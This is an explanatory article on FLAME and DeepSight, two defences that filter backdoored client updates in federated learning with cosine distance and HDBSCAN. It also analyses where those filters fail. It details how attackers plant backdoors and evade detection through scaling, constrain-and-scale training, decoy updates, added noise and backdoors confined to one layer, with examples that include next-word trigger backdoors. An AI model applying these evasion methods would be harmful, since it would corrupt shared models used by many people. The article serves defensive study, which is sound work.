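# Filtering malicious federated learning updates with HDBSCAN and cosine distance: FLAME and DeepSight

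## Federated learning and the problem of backdoored updates

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate clients. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the result to a central server, which combines the results into a new shared model. Typical applications are word suggestion on phone keyboards, medical image recognition and network intrusion detection, which all involve sensitive data. Because the server never receives the data, it cannot directly check what a client trained on, or how. An attacker who controls some of the clients can therefore plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes the shared model give the attacker's chosen answer on certain inputs and act normally otherwise.

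FLAME and DeepSight are defences against backdoored updates. Both appeared at security conferences in 2022 and came from overlapping teams centred on the Technical University of Darmstadt. They run on the server, where they cluster the incoming updates with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups in data. They then discard the updates that look suspicious and limit the influence of the rest.

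### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round t, the server sends every participating client the current global model, Gₜ₋₁, which is a list of neural network weights. Client i trains this model on its private data and returns its local model, Wᵢ. The server averages the local models into the next global model, Gₜ. In the original form of federated averaging, the server multiplies each Wᵢ by sᵢ/s, where sᵢ is the number of training examples that client i reports and s is the total over all clients, so clients that report more data have more influence on Gₜ.

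Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, and Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *DeepSight*, drop this weighting and give each of the n clients the same share:

Gₜ = (1/n) · (W₁ + … + Wₙ) = Gₜ₋₁ + (1/n) · (U₁ + … + Uₙ)

Here Uᵢ = Wᵢ − Gₜ₋₁ is the client's update, the change that its training made to the global model. Clients get equal shares because the server cannot verify sᵢ, and a malicious client can report a huge dataset to multiply its influence. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) point out in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* that a client can also inflate the count without lying, by generating more examples or cloning the ones it has.

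Equal shares close that loophole and leave two others open. An average puts no limit on how long an update may be. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no fixed weighted sum withstands even one participant that may submit any vector it likes, since that participant can offset everyone else's contribution and steer the result anywhere. (Their attacker knows the other submissions, which is more than FLAME and DeepSight grant theirs.)

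Giving every client equal weight also lets an attacker gain influence by adding clients. Fung and colleagues trained a digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding the images of a single digit, and added malicious clients whose data were 1s labelled as 7s. The final model classified 35.9% of 1s as 7s with one malicious client and 96.2% with two. Accuracy on the other nine digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. Two malicious clients among twelve were enough because only one honest client held any 1s, so the attacker had the majority on that digit.

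### What counts as a backdoor

Rieger and colleagues tested backdoors in next-word prediction, which phone keyboards use to suggest words. One backdoor makes the model suggest "nokia" after "adore my old", and another makes it suggest "bing" after "search online using". The attacker gets covert advertising, while users who never type the trigger see ordinary suggestions. The model in these tests learned from Reddit posts, with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and 100 clients per round, ten of them malicious. Without a defence, the Nokia backdoor worked on 100% of trigger inputs. Next-word prediction is hard, and accuracy in the low twenties is normal. The backdoored model's accuracy on ordinary suggestions was 22.5%, compared with 22.6% without an attack, so monitoring overall accuracy would not have revealed the backdoor.

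The attacker has good reason to keep the attack unnoticed. A server operator who notices it can repeat the round with different subsets of clients until the symptoms disappear, even without knowing which clients are responsible.

An attack meant only to ruin accuracy does not need to hide its effects. When Nguyen and colleagues ran one on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, accuracy fell from 92.16% to 46.72%. With FLAME in place, it was 91.31%. They consider this type of attack easier to handle because a server can test each submitted model and reject the poor ones. This requires test data on the server, which their own setting does not assume. Even so, a loss of half the model's accuracy is obvious to anyone who uses it, unlike a backdoor.

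### Poisoned data and manipulated models

An attacker can plant a backdoor through the training data or through the submitted model. Data poisoning is the weaker method: the attacker adds mislabelled examples to a client's dataset, and the client's software trains on them as usual. In intrusion detection, the attacker can generate malware traffic while the system is recording what it will treat as normal traffic, without breaking into the training machine. The main setting is the poisoned data rate, the fraction of the client's training data that serves the backdoor.

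Model poisoning requires full control of the client, which lets the attacker alter the training procedure and edit the resulting weights before submission. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain why an attacker would do this. Averaging cancels most of what a simple backdoored model contributes, and the shared model soon forgets the rest, so they scaled up the malicious update to survive the averaging. A variant called constrain-and-scale also adds a penalty to the training objective for conspicuous differences from the global model. Most of the results for FLAME and DeepSight use this attack.

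### Three kinds of backdoored update

Nguyen and colleagues represent each update as a vector, with a direction and a length, and classify backdoored updates by how they differ from the honest majority.

- One kind points in a clearly different direction. It comes from training hard on the backdoor, with a high poisoned data rate or many passes over the data, and it carries a strong backdoor.
- Another points roughly where honest updates point but is much too long, because the attacker has scaled it up.
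- The last resembles honest updates in both direction and length. The attacker gets there by constraining the training or by scaling the update down.

FLAME handles each kind of malicious update with a separate step. It filters out updates that point in the wrong direction, shortens ("clips") any update above a length limit, and adds random noise to counter malicious updates that resemble benign ones. Nguyen and colleagues use the filter to remove only high-impact malicious updates, because an attacker who fully controls a client can make its update as hard to detect as they wish.

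### What the attacker and the server can do

In both papers' threat model, the attacker fully controls fewer than half of the clients, including their data, training and submitted updates. The attacker also knows how the server works, including the algorithm and settings of any defence, so neither defence can rely on a secret threshold. The attacker cannot tamper with the server or honest clients, and DeepSight also assumes that the attacker cannot access honest clients' data or updates.

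The server has no training or test data. Rieger and colleagues state this outright. Nguyen and colleagues say that a defence cannot generally assume the server has such data, and they criticise a rival defence for needing a clean dataset there. Without data, the server cannot make the most obvious check, running each model on known examples. Even with ordinary test data, that check would miss most backdoors, because only the attacker knows the trigger. The server can therefore only compare the submitted models with one another and with the previous global model.

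### How the papers keep score

Two measures describe the final model and two describe the filter.

| Measure | Definition | Label in FLAME | Label in DeepSight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of trigger inputs that get the attacker's answer | BA | BA |
| Main-task accuracy | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | MA | MA |
| Removal precision | Share of removed updates that were malicious | TPR | PRC |
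| Accepted-benign share | Share of accepted updates that were benign | TNR | NPV |

The attack success rate can be above zero even without an attack, because a model with no backdoor sometimes gives the attacker's intended answer by mistake. In one of Rieger and colleagues' image tests, the rate without an attack was 11.2%.

FLAME uses the labels "TPR" and "TNR" in a nonstandard way. They normally stand for true positive rate, the share of all malicious updates that a filter catches, and true negative rate, the share of all benign updates that it lets through. FLAME instead defines TPR as the share of removed updates that are malicious, and TNR as the share of accepted updates that are benign. Suppose 10 of 100 clients are malicious and a filter removes 45 updates, including all 10 malicious ones. FLAME's TPR is then 10/45, or 22.2%, and its TNR is 55/55, or 100%, which match the percentages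 reported for FLAME on the Reddit data. Read in the usual sense, a TPR of 22.2% would mean that the filter missed nearly four in five malicious updates, when in this example it missed none. The filter also discarded updates from 35 of the 90 honest clients, a loss that neither figure measures directly.

FLAME gives clear formulas for TPR and TNR, but its wording doesn't always match them. Its verbal definition of TNR describes the usual true negative rate, and at least one result uses that meaning too. When half the clients were malicious and FLAME accepted every model, the paper reports a TNR of 100%, where its formula yields 50%. DeepSight shows that the main comparison follows the formulas, which compute precision and negative predictive value. It lists FLAME under its earlier name, FLGuard, and reports 59.5% precision and 100% negative predictive value on the network-traffic data. FLAME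 reports the same two numbers as TPR and TNR.

A high accepted-benign share can also be empty. With 10% of clients malicious, a filter that removes nobody scores 90%.

### Earlier filters and the gaps they left

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, accepts only one update per round. The server assumes that at most f of the n clients are malicious. It adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbors and accepts the update with the lowest total. The guarantee requires that 2f + 2 < n and that honest clients all draw from the same distribution. When clients' data differ, Krum is unlikely to select an update from an unusual but honest client, and it can select a malicious update that lies close to other malicious ones. This seems to have happened in the Darmstadt tests on Reddit, where Krum had a removal precision of 9.1% and an accepted-benign share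 of zero. Those figures would result if the one accepted update was malicious and so were nine of the 99 discarded ones.

Multi-Krum averages several submissions instead of adopting one, but Fung and colleagues found that it too removed honest clients when their data came from different distributions. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust and tightened the known bounds for Krum. These bounds limit the error in estimating the mean of the honest updates, so a backdoor that needs only a small shift from that mean could fit within them.

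*AUROR* (Shen, Tople and Saxena, 2016) examines each parameter separately. It splits the clients into two groups using k-means, which needs the number of groups in advance. If the centres of the two groups are far enough apart, it treats the parameter as indicative and the smaller group as suspect. The server removes any client that falls into the suspect group on more than half of the indicative parameters. Shen and colleagues reported that this caught every malicious client on two image datasets when 10% to 30% of clients were malicious. However, the malicious clients in their main attack trained only on mislabelled images, which made their updates very conspicuous. The method also assumes that honest clients' values are distributed alike, and an attacker can use decoy updates to fill one of the two groups, leaving the backdoored updates in the other with the honest ones. Against the constrain-and-scale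 attack on Reddit, its accepted-benign share was 90%, the same as if it had removed no clients, and the backdoor worked every time.

FoolsGold, proposed by Fung and colleagues, treats similar updates, rather than outliers, as suspicious. It is designed to stop an attacker who runs many clients towards one goal, so it looks for updates that point in nearly the same direction and reduces the influence of the clients that sent them. It needs no estimate of the number of attackers, and it remained effective with 990 malicious clients against ten honest ones. However, it does not stop a lone attacker, because no other client sends similar malicious updates. It also relies on other defences to handle scaled-up updates.

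FoolsGold's assumption that honest clients' data are dissimilar is more contested. Fung and colleagues varied the overlap from none to complete, and the attack success rate stayed below 1%. Nguyen and colleagues, using their own reimplementation and the constrain-and-scale attack, found that FoolsGold stopped the backdoor on Reddit, where users write very differently, but left it 100% effective on CIFAR-10 and network traffic. Rieger and colleagues think FoolsGold probably failed on the traffic data because honest devices there behave too much alike. The two sets of tests used different attacks, so the results do not strictly contradict each other, but the later tests used the harder attack.

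### The order of operations

In each aggregation round, FLAME first measures how much the submitted models differ in direction. It then uses HDBSCAN to find one cluster that contains more than half of them, and the server drops everything outside it. The server clips the remaining updates to the same maximum length, averages them with equal weight, adds random Gaussian noise and sends out the result as the new global model.

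DeepSight also filters first, but it allows several clusters. It accepts or rejects each cluster as a whole, depending on how many of its updates appear to come from training on suspiciously uniform labels. It then clips and averages the remaining updates without adding noise. In the last round of training, the server instead averages each cluster separately, including rejected ones, and sends each client the model from its own cluster.

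## Cosine distance: what is compared when two updates are compared

Cosine distance measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. For vectors u and v with p entries each, it is

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The dot product u · v is u₁v₁ + … + uₚvₚ, and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of u₁² + … + uₚ². The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The distance is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

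### Why length drops out

Multiplying u by a positive number λ multiplies both the dot product and ‖u‖ by λ, so the two factors cancel and the cosine distance stays the same. Both papers give this as their reason for using cosine distance, and Rieger and colleagues contrast it with the Euclidean distance used in Krum. An attacker chooses the length of a malicious update, and could easily change how it compares with the others if the filter depended on length. Cosine distance prevents this, and clipping handles overlong updates separately.

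The papers focus mostly on scaled-up updates, but Euclidean distance is arguably worse at handling short ones. If all honest updates have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, any two are √2, or about 1.41, apart. An update of almost no length is only about 1 away from each of them, whatever its direction, so it looks more typical than any honest update. Shrinking an update doesn't change its cosine distance from the others, so an attacker gains nothing by doing it when cosine distance is used.

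Multiplying an update by a positive factor leaves its cosine with another update unchanged, but a negative factor flips the cosine's sign and turns a distance d into 2 − d. DeepSight mistakenly states in an appendix proof that any nonzero factor leaves the cosine unchanged. The error has no practical effect on the defence, because boosting and clipping both use positive factors, and an attacker who reversed a malicious update would push the model away from the backdoor.

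### Full models and updates

The cancellation works only if the defense compares the same vector that the attacker scales. FLAME is ambiguous about which vector it compares. Its text describes measuring angles between "model updates", but the distance equation and the algorithm listing both use Wᵢ and Wⱼ, the full local models. The paper also sometimes calls Wᵢ an update. A few lines after the distance step, the listing subtracts the global model before clipping.

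The choice matters because each local model Wᵢ is the sum of the same global model G and that client's update Uᵢ. In a model with two weights, for example, G might be (10, 0), an honest update (0.1, 1) and a malicious update (1, 0.1). The updates are almost at right angles, but the full models, (10.1, 1) and (11, 0.1), point in nearly the same direction. If the attacker multiplies the malicious update by 10, the malicious model becomes (20, 1).

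| | Distance between updates | Distance between full models |
|---|---|---|
| Original malicious update | 0.80 | 0.004 |
| Malicious update × 10 | 0.80 | 0.0012 |

Cosine distance between updates is scale-invariant, so scaling the malicious update tenfold does not change it. The same scaling cuts the distance between the full models by more than two thirds, which makes the malicious client look more like the honest one even though its update now moves the global model ten times as far.

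The drop is specific to this example, in which the malicious update lies almost along G. If the malicious update is (0.1, −1) instead, multiplying it by 10 raises the full-model distance from 0.019 to 0.33, and dividing it by 10 lowers the distance to 0.006. A simple approximation covers all of these cases except the two scaled-up ones, where the update is no longer short compared with G. Let Aᵢ be the part of Uᵢ at right angles to G. For short updates,

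d(Wᵢ, Wⱼ) ≈ ‖Aᵢ − Aⱼ‖² / (2‖G‖²)

In the table's first row, this gives 0.9²/200, or about 0.004. The right-hand side is the squared Euclidean distance between updates, with one direction left out, divided by a constant. In a network with millions of weights, leaving out one direction usually changes little, so comparing full models by cosine distance is usually close to comparing updates by Euclidean distance, the measure that cosine distance was supposed to improve on. Comparing full models this way would usually make boosted updates stand out more and shrunken ones less.

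HDBSCAN can handle distances this small because it has no fixed cut-off for how close two points must be, but rounding could be a problem. If two updates differ by a thousandth of the global model's length, their full-model distance is about 0.0000005. 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so there are only about eight distinguishable steps between zero and that distance. Nguyen and colleagues found that honest updates get shorter as training goes on, so the risk would grow in later rounds.

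The same approximation helps explain what the constrain-and-scale attack hides. Rieger and colleagues give the cosine distance between the malicious model and the global model as an example of its penalty term. For a short update, this distance is roughly ‖A‖²/(2‖G‖²), where A is again the part at right angles to G. Such a penalty limits how far the malicious model moves from the global model but does not steer the update towards honest updates, so a filter that compares updates can still find a difference in direction.

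### What implementations compare

The best evidence of what FLAME's designers intended comes from a later hardware version. *FLAIRS* (Li, Rieger and colleagues, 2023), three of whose five authors had also worked on FLAME, implements the whole FLAME algorithm on FPGAs, which are reconfigurable chips, to make it faster. The design subtracts the global model from each local model, calculates cosine distances between the differences, and reuses the lengths of those differences for clipping. This supports reading FLAME's Wᵢ as an update in the clustering step, though it does not establish what code produced the results published in 2022. A filter that follows the printed algorithm literally will lack the scale invariance claimed in the text.

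Implementers also have to decide which numbers go into the vector. FLAME's definition covers only weights and biases. In a GitHub issue titled *TL;DR:在实现FLAME的聚类时包含了BN统计量* (roughly, "FLAME clustering implementation includes BN statistics"), a user pointed out that an unofficial reimplementation uses nearly everything stored in the model, including batch-normalisation statistics. These are running means and variances of the signals inside the network, which each client calculates from its own data. The user worried that including them could make honest clients with unusual data look like outliers, but gave no measurements. The concern is plausible because large entries dominate a cosine, and nothing keeps these statistics on the same scale as the weights.

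### DeepSight's much shorter vector

DeepSight's cosine comparison uses only the biases of the output layer. An output bias is a number that the network adds to the score of one class, whatever the input. The server subtracts the global model's output biases from each client's and computes the cosine distances between the resulting vectors. Multiplying a client's update by a positive constant therefore doesn't change its distances to the others. Each vector has one entry per class, so it has ten entries for CIFAR-10 and about 50,000 for the Reddit model, which has roughly 20 million weights.

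These few numbers carry information about a client's labels. In the usual way of training a classifier, each example raises the bias of its correct class and lowers the biases of the others in proportion to the probabilities that the model gave them. Over one training step, the bias update therefore points towards the classes that were more common in the client's data than the model predicted. Clients with similar label mixes get similar directions, which suits DeepSight's aim of grouping clients with similar data. (DeepSight combines this comparison with other features of the output layer and of the model's predictions.)

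The drawback is that the biases contain very little information about the inputs. In one of Rieger and colleagues' tests, the backdoor made the model classify cars in front of a striped background as birds. In the bias update, the poisoned examples mainly show up as extra "bird" labels, and an honest client with many bird photos would cause a similar shift. This comparison also misses changes to earlier layers unless they affect how the output biases change during training.

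### What direction cannot show

The cosine distance between full updates can miss a backdoor because each update covers so many weights. Suppose a malicious update equals an honest one plus an extra change at right angles to it that is r times as long. The cosine distance between the two updates is 1 − 1/√(1 + r²), or roughly r²/2 when r is small. In a model with 20 million weights, an extra change to 2,000 of them, each ten times the size of a typical honest change, gives r = 0.1 and a distance of only 0.005. Updates from honest clients with different data can easily be further apart than that.

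A large enough extra change would turn the whole update vector, even if it involved only a few weights. But a backdoor confined to one part of the network may not need such a large change. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) raises this problem for FLTrust, a defence that compares each client's update with one the server trains on trusted data. If the backdoor sits in a single layer, the cosine for the whole model can look normal.

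Honest updates also may not point in similar directions. The cosine between two random directions in p dimensions is typically around 1/√p. For FLAME's CIFAR-10 model, which has about 2.7 million weights, that is 0.0006, so two random directions would be almost perpendicular. Honest updates are not random, since all clients start from the same model and learn related tasks, but the part they share can be small compared with the part specific to each client.

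Suppose each honest update consists of a shared part and an individual part three times as long, with all of these parts at right angles to one another. Any two honest updates then have a cosine of 0.1 and a cosine distance of 0.9. An update at right angles to them is at a distance of 1, so the filter has to separate 0.9 from 1. If a malicious update keeps the shared part and replaces the individual part with a backdoor of the same length, it is also at a distance of 0.9 from each honest update, and the filter cannot use these distances to distinguish it from an honest one.

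The more clients' data differ, the longer the individual parts of their updates tend to be, and the lower the cosine similarity between honest updates. *FTA* (2023), a paper on a backdoor attack with adaptable triggers, gives this naturally low similarity as the reason FLAME's filter was weaker on two image datasets with heterogeneous clients. DeepSight's ten-entry vectors on CIFAR-10 are less prone to the problem, because random directions in ten dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.3. That advantage mostly disappears when a model predicts among 50,000 words, because the vectors then have 50,000 entries.

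Rieger and colleagues tested clustering on cosine distance alone, without DeepSight's other features. When half of each malicious client's training data was poisoned to train the backdoor, this caught every malicious update on all three types of smart-home device they tested. When only 10% was poisoned, it still caught all of them for a weather station, but only 16.7% for a camera and none for a smart plug. Weaker training on the backdoor thus made malicious directions hard to distinguish on some devices. The complete DeepSight filter, which also uses the other features, caught every malicious update in these tests.

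An update's direction can change without much change in the model's behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attacker who adds random noise to malicious models trained on network traffic, and found that a noise level of 0.034 altered the cosine distances with little effect on the backdoor. That level is small for a single weight, but if it is the standard deviation of the noise on each of the model's roughly 507,000 weights, the noise vector has a length of about 24. FLAME as a whole still kept the attack success rate at 0%.

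## The density cluster: how HDBSCAN works and how FLAME uses it

Cosine distance gives the server one number for every pair of updates, or 4,950 numbers for 100 clients. To decide which updates to accept, the server has to use these distances to group the updates. FLAME and DeepSight both do this with HDBSCAN, which Ricardo Campello, Davoud Moulavi and Jörg Sander introduced in 2013. HDBSCAN finds groups of points that are packed more densely than their surroundings and labels points outside these groups as outliers.

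As an example small enough to work through by hand, suppose seven updates point in the directions 0, 2, 5, 9, 14, 30 and 31 degrees, and that the first five are honest and the last two malicious. FLAME uses cosine distances instead of angles, but cosine distance increases with the angle up to 180 degrees, so HDBSCAN joins the updates in the same order either way.

### Two older ways to form groups

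With k-means, the user chooses the number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. In the example with k = 2, the centres settle at 6 and 30.5 degrees, and the two groups are exactly the honest and the malicious updates.

The result depends on two being the right number of groups. If the attacker adds an eighth update at 120 degrees, the best division into two groups puts that update alone in one group and the original seven in the other. A filter that rejects the smaller group would then accept both of the original malicious updates. Nguyen and colleagues object more generally that an attacker who plants at least as many different backdoors as there are groups can probably get one of them into the same group as the honest updates.

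HDBSCAN extends DBSCAN, an algorithm that links points lying within a chosen radius of each other. The user sets the radius and doesn't have to specify the number of groups. (DBSCAN also has a setting for how many neighbours a point needs, which doesn't matter here.) In the example, any radius from 5 degrees to just under 16 groups the updates correctly. A radius of 4 degrees cuts off the honest update at 14 degrees, and a radius of 16 joins all seven updates.

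The server has no good way to pick the radius in advance, because the angles between honest updates depend on how much the clients' data differ, and the server has no access to that data. A single radius also applies the same density threshold to every group. HDBSCAN in effect tries every radius and keeps the groups that persist over a wide range of radii.

### How HDBSCAN finds its clusters

Both Darmstadt papers cite the Python library hdbscan, by McInnes, Healy and Astels, for HDBSCAN. The library's documentation describes the algorithm in five steps.

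The first step estimates how crowded each point's neighbourhood is. The core distance of a point x, written coreₖ(x), is the distance to its kth nearest neighbour, so a small value means a crowded neighbourhood. HDBSCAN then replaces the distance between any two points a and b with their mutual reachability distance:

dₖ(a, b) = max{coreₖ(a), coreₖ(b), d(a, b)}

This leaves distances inside crowded regions mostly unchanged and pushes isolated points away from other points. With k = 2, for example, the updates at 2 and 5 degrees have core distances of 3 and 4, so the distance between them grows only from 3 to 4. The malicious updates at 30 and 31 degrees have core distances of 16 and 17, because each has only one close neighbour. The distance between them grows from 1 to 17, so the pair no longer looks dense.

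In the second step, HDBSCAN builds a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the points. One way to build it is to start from any point and keep adding the shortest link from the tree to a point outside it. For 100 clients, the tree has 99 of the 4,950 possible links. The remaining steps need only these 99, because removing every link above a given length leaves the same groups in the tree as in the full set.

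The third step turns the tree into a hierarchy by adding its links from shortest to longest and recording which groups each one joins. With the original distances, the links in the example have lengths of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 16 degrees. From the top down, the hierarchy starts with all seven updates in one group, which splits at a distance of 16 degrees into the five honest updates and the malicious pair. The update at 14 degrees then splits off from the honest group at a distance of 5 degrees, the update at 9 degrees splits off at a distance of 4 degrees, and so on.

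Most of these breaks separate only one or two points from a larger group. The fourth step therefore applies a minimum cluster size. If both sides of a break reach the minimum, HDBSCAN treats them as two new clusters. If only one side does, the old cluster continues on that side, and the points on the other side "fall out" of it. If neither side does, the cluster ends there.

Finally, HDBSCAN decides which clusters to report. It measures closeness as λ = 1/distance, which rises as the distance falls, and gives each cluster C a stability score:

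stability(C) = Σ (λₚ − λ_birth), summed over the points p in C

Here λ_birth is the value at which the cluster split off from its parent, and λₚ is the value at which point p left the cluster. A cluster scores highly if it has many points that stay together over a wide range of distances. HDBSCAN works up from the smallest clusters. It keeps the children if their total score is higher than their parent's, and otherwise keeps the parent.

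With a minimum cluster size of 2, the first break in the example creates two clusters. The malicious pair appears at λ = 1/16 and ends at λ = 1, which gives a stability of 2 × (1 − 1/16), or about 1.88. The five honest updates score about 1.47. The group of all seven scores 7 × 1/16, or about 0.44, so HDBSCAN reports the two smaller clusters. HDBSCAN still counts the honest update at 14 degrees as a member of its cluster, even though it falls out first, because it belonged to the cluster when the cluster formed.

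That is the correct grouping, but the server can't tell from it which cluster is malicious. DeepSight judges each cluster by evidence about the clients' labels. FLAME doesn't need to identify the malicious cluster because it accepts only a cluster that contains a majority of the clients.

### FLAME's two settings

FLAME sets the minimum cluster size to n/2 + 1, where n is the number of clients, and k (`min_samples` in the library) to 1. For seven clients the minimum is 4 after rounding down, and for 100 it is 51.

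FLAME sets min_samples to 1, which switches off the density adjustment. A point's core distance is then at most the distance to its closest neighbour, so it cannot exceed the point's distance to any other point. The largest of the three terms in the mutual reachability formula is therefore always the original distance, d(a, b). This leaves single-linkage clustering, which joins two groups as soon as any member of one is close enough to any member of the other. FLAME therefore loses the protection that the adjustment was designed to give against stray points. According to the hdbscan documentation, one badly placed point can act as a bridge between two dense groups under single linkage.

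Anyone reimplementing FLAME has to set min_samples explicitly, because the library otherwise uses the minimum cluster size. With 100 clients, k would then be 51, and the adjustment would change most of the distances.

The minimum cluster size, which is more than half of the updates, has a larger effect. Two separate groups cannot both be that large, so no split in the hierarchy produces two new clusters. The only possible cluster is the one at the top, which initially contains every update. Stability scores don't affect the result because there are no other clusters to compare it with.

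McInnes, Astels and Healy's *Source code for hdbscan.hdbscan_* shows that the HDBSCAN library will not return a single cluster unless the user turns on an option called allow_single_cluster. Without that option, FLAME's two published settings would make every update an outlier and leave the server with nothing to average. Nguyen and colleagues do not mention it, but they must have turned it on or used code that behaves differently.

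### Which updates count as members

Allowing a single cluster raises another problem, because the top cluster contains every point when it forms and the usual membership rule would accept them all. McInnes's code, in *hdbscan tree*, makes an exception for this case and counts a point as a member only if it stays until the cluster ends. The machine-learning library scikit-learn has its own version of HDBSCAN, which contains the same exception in *_tree.pyx*.

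In the seven-update example, the cluster ends when every group it would split into has fewer than four updates. Adding the links in order of length shows where this happens.

| Link added | Length | Largest group | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–31 | 1° | 30, 31 | 2 |
| 0–2 | 2° | 0, 2 and 30, 31 (tied) | 2 |
| 2–5 | 3° | 0, 2, 5 | 3 |
| 5–9 | 4° | 0, 2, 5, 9 | 4 |
| 9–14 | 5° | 0, 2, 5, 9, 14 | 5 |
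| 14–30 | 16° | all seven | 7 |

The group first reaches four members, a majority, with the 4-degree link, so FLAME accepts the updates at 0, 2, 5 and 9 degrees. It rejects the malicious pair. It also rejects the honest update at 14 degrees because the group already had a majority without it, even though that update is 5 degrees from its nearest honest neighbour and 16 from the nearest malicious one.

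With these settings, the server links updates from the closest pair upwards, stops as soon as one linked group contains more than half of them, and accepts that group. This is the same as running DBSCAN with the smallest radius that puts a majority of updates in one cluster. That probably explains why Nguyen and colleagues could replace HDBSCAN with DBSCAN and a search for the radius in a privacy-preserving version of FLAME, with little loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, however, the DBSCAN version removed every malicious update, while the standard one let some through.

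The rule always accepts at least n/2 + 1 updates. It accepts all of them when the link that creates the majority joins two groups that each hold half the updates. This would explain why FLAME accepted every update when exactly half of the clients were malicious. If 50 honest and 50 malicious updates form two separate groups, neither reaches the required 51, so the first group large enough is the merged group of all 100.

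FLAME's appendix describes a different selection, in which every group in the hierarchy with more than half of the updates is a candidate and HDBSCAN picks the one with the best stability value. The appendix gives no formula for that value. If the standard score applies to each candidate separately, the group of four in the example scores 4 × (1/4 − 1/5) = 0.20, the group of five scores 5 × (1/5 − 1/16) = 0.69 and the group of seven scores 0.44. HDBSCAN would then pick the group of five, and the update at 14 degrees would stay in.

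The library's rule more likely produced the published results. The appendix says that it follows the implementation by McInnes and colleagues, which Rieger and colleagues used in their experiments. The number of updates the filter removed also fits the library's rule well.

### How many honest updates the filter removed

FLAME's main test of its filter used the constrain-and-scale attack on three datasets. The table lists removal precision and then the accepted-benign share, both in percent. AFA (Adaptive Federated Averaging) rejects updates whose cosine distance to the average model is unusually high or low.

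| Filter | Reddit | CIFAR-10 | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 22.2 / 100 | 23.8 / 86.2 | 59.5 / 100 |
| FoolsGold | 100 / 100 | 0 / 90.0 | 32.7 / 84.4 |
| AFA | 0 / 88.9 | 100 / 100 | 4.5 / 69.2 |
| AUROR | 0 / 90.0 | 0 / 90.0 | 0 / 70.2 |
| Krum | 9.1 / 0 | 8.2 / 0 | 24.2 / 0 |

FLAME accepted only honest updates on the Reddit and network traffic data, and it was the only filter to do so on the traffic data. However, more than three quarters of the updates it removed on Reddit and CIFAR-10 were also honest.

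Nguyen and colleagues do not give the underlying counts, but some can be reconstructed. The Reddit figures match 10 malicious updates among 45 removed. For network traffic, Rieger and colleagues used a malicious share of 25% and report the same percentages as the FLAME paper for several filters. FLAME accepted only honest updates there, so it must have removed all the malicious ones. Its precision of 59.5% then matches 25 malicious updates among 42 removed.

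Other rows support the reconstruction. With 25 malicious clients among 100, FoolsGold's two traffic figures fit 18 malicious updates among 55 removed, AFA's fit 1 among 22, and AUROR's fit none among 16. These counts reproduce both published percentages in each row to the last digit.

Rieger and colleagues also tested FLGuard, the earlier version of FLAME, on the Reddit task and found that 20.4% of the updates it removed were malicious. That is consistent with 10 malicious updates among 49 removed, which would leave 51 of 100 accepted, the smallest possible majority. The library's rule makes this outcome likely when honest updates are scattered. If these updates join the largest group one at a time, the group stops growing at its 51st member. It can end up larger only if the last link adds several updates at once, as it would have had to in the tests where FLAME accepted 55 or 58.

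The same reconstruction does not work for the CIFAR-10 column. FLAME's set-up for that dataset has 20 malicious clients among 100, so its two percentages would require about 62 removals, but the majority rule allows at most 49. FoolsGold and AUROR removed no malicious updates on CIFAR-10, and 10% of the updates they accepted were malicious, so at most 10% of all updates in their tests were malicious. FLAME's figures imply a share between 13.8% and 23.8%. The column may combine different set-ups or average over several rounds.

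### Why removal precision rises with the number of attackers

FLAME can remove at most 49 of 100 updates, so its removal precision has a floor when it catches every malicious update. The floor is 10/49, or 20.4%, with 10 malicious updates and 40/49, or 81.6%, with 40. The next table compares the published figures with these floors, using the reconstructed counts. Its last row comes from a test with several backdoors, described below.

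| Test | Removal precision | Matching count | Floor | Honest updates removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLGuard, Reddit | 20.4% | 10 of 49 | 20.4% | 39 of 90 |
| FLAME, Reddit | 22.2% | 10 of 45 | 20.4% | 35 of 90 |
| FLAME, network traffic | 59.5% | 25 of 42 | 51.0% | 17 of 75 |
| FLAME, several backdoors | 95.2% | 40 of 42 | 81.6% | 2 of 60 |

Precision rises from 20.4% to 95.2%, while the total number of removed updates stays between 42 and 49. Most of the apparent improvement comes from having more malicious updates to remove. A server operator who expects few attackers can therefore expect most rejected clients to be honest.

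FLAME can also reject up to 49 out of 100 honest clients when there is no attack, because it always stops at the first majority. Nguyen and colleagues criticise earlier two-group filters for removing many honest updates when nobody attacks, but their own rule has the same weakness.

FLAME seems to have a modest effect on training speed. In a test with only honest clients, training models for six types of smart-home device, FLAME needed an average of 1.67 extra rounds, and at most four, to reach 99% of the accuracy achieved without a defence. These figures describe average accuracy, and the loss may fall mainly on clients with unusual data, whose updates are the last to join the group.

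### Decoys and several backdoors at once

Rieger and colleagues ran a test on network traffic data with 25 malicious clients, 20 of which sent backdoored updates while the other five sent random updates as decoys. K-means, set to form two groups, put the decoys in one and everything else in the other, so a filter that rejected the smaller group accepted all the backdoored updates.

When Rieger and colleagues let HDBSCAN find any number of clusters, as DeepSight does, it separated the honest, backdoored and random updates. When they allowed only a majority cluster, as FLAME does, it rejected the backdoored and random updates but also many honest ones. They plot a single case and do not report how often each method succeeds.

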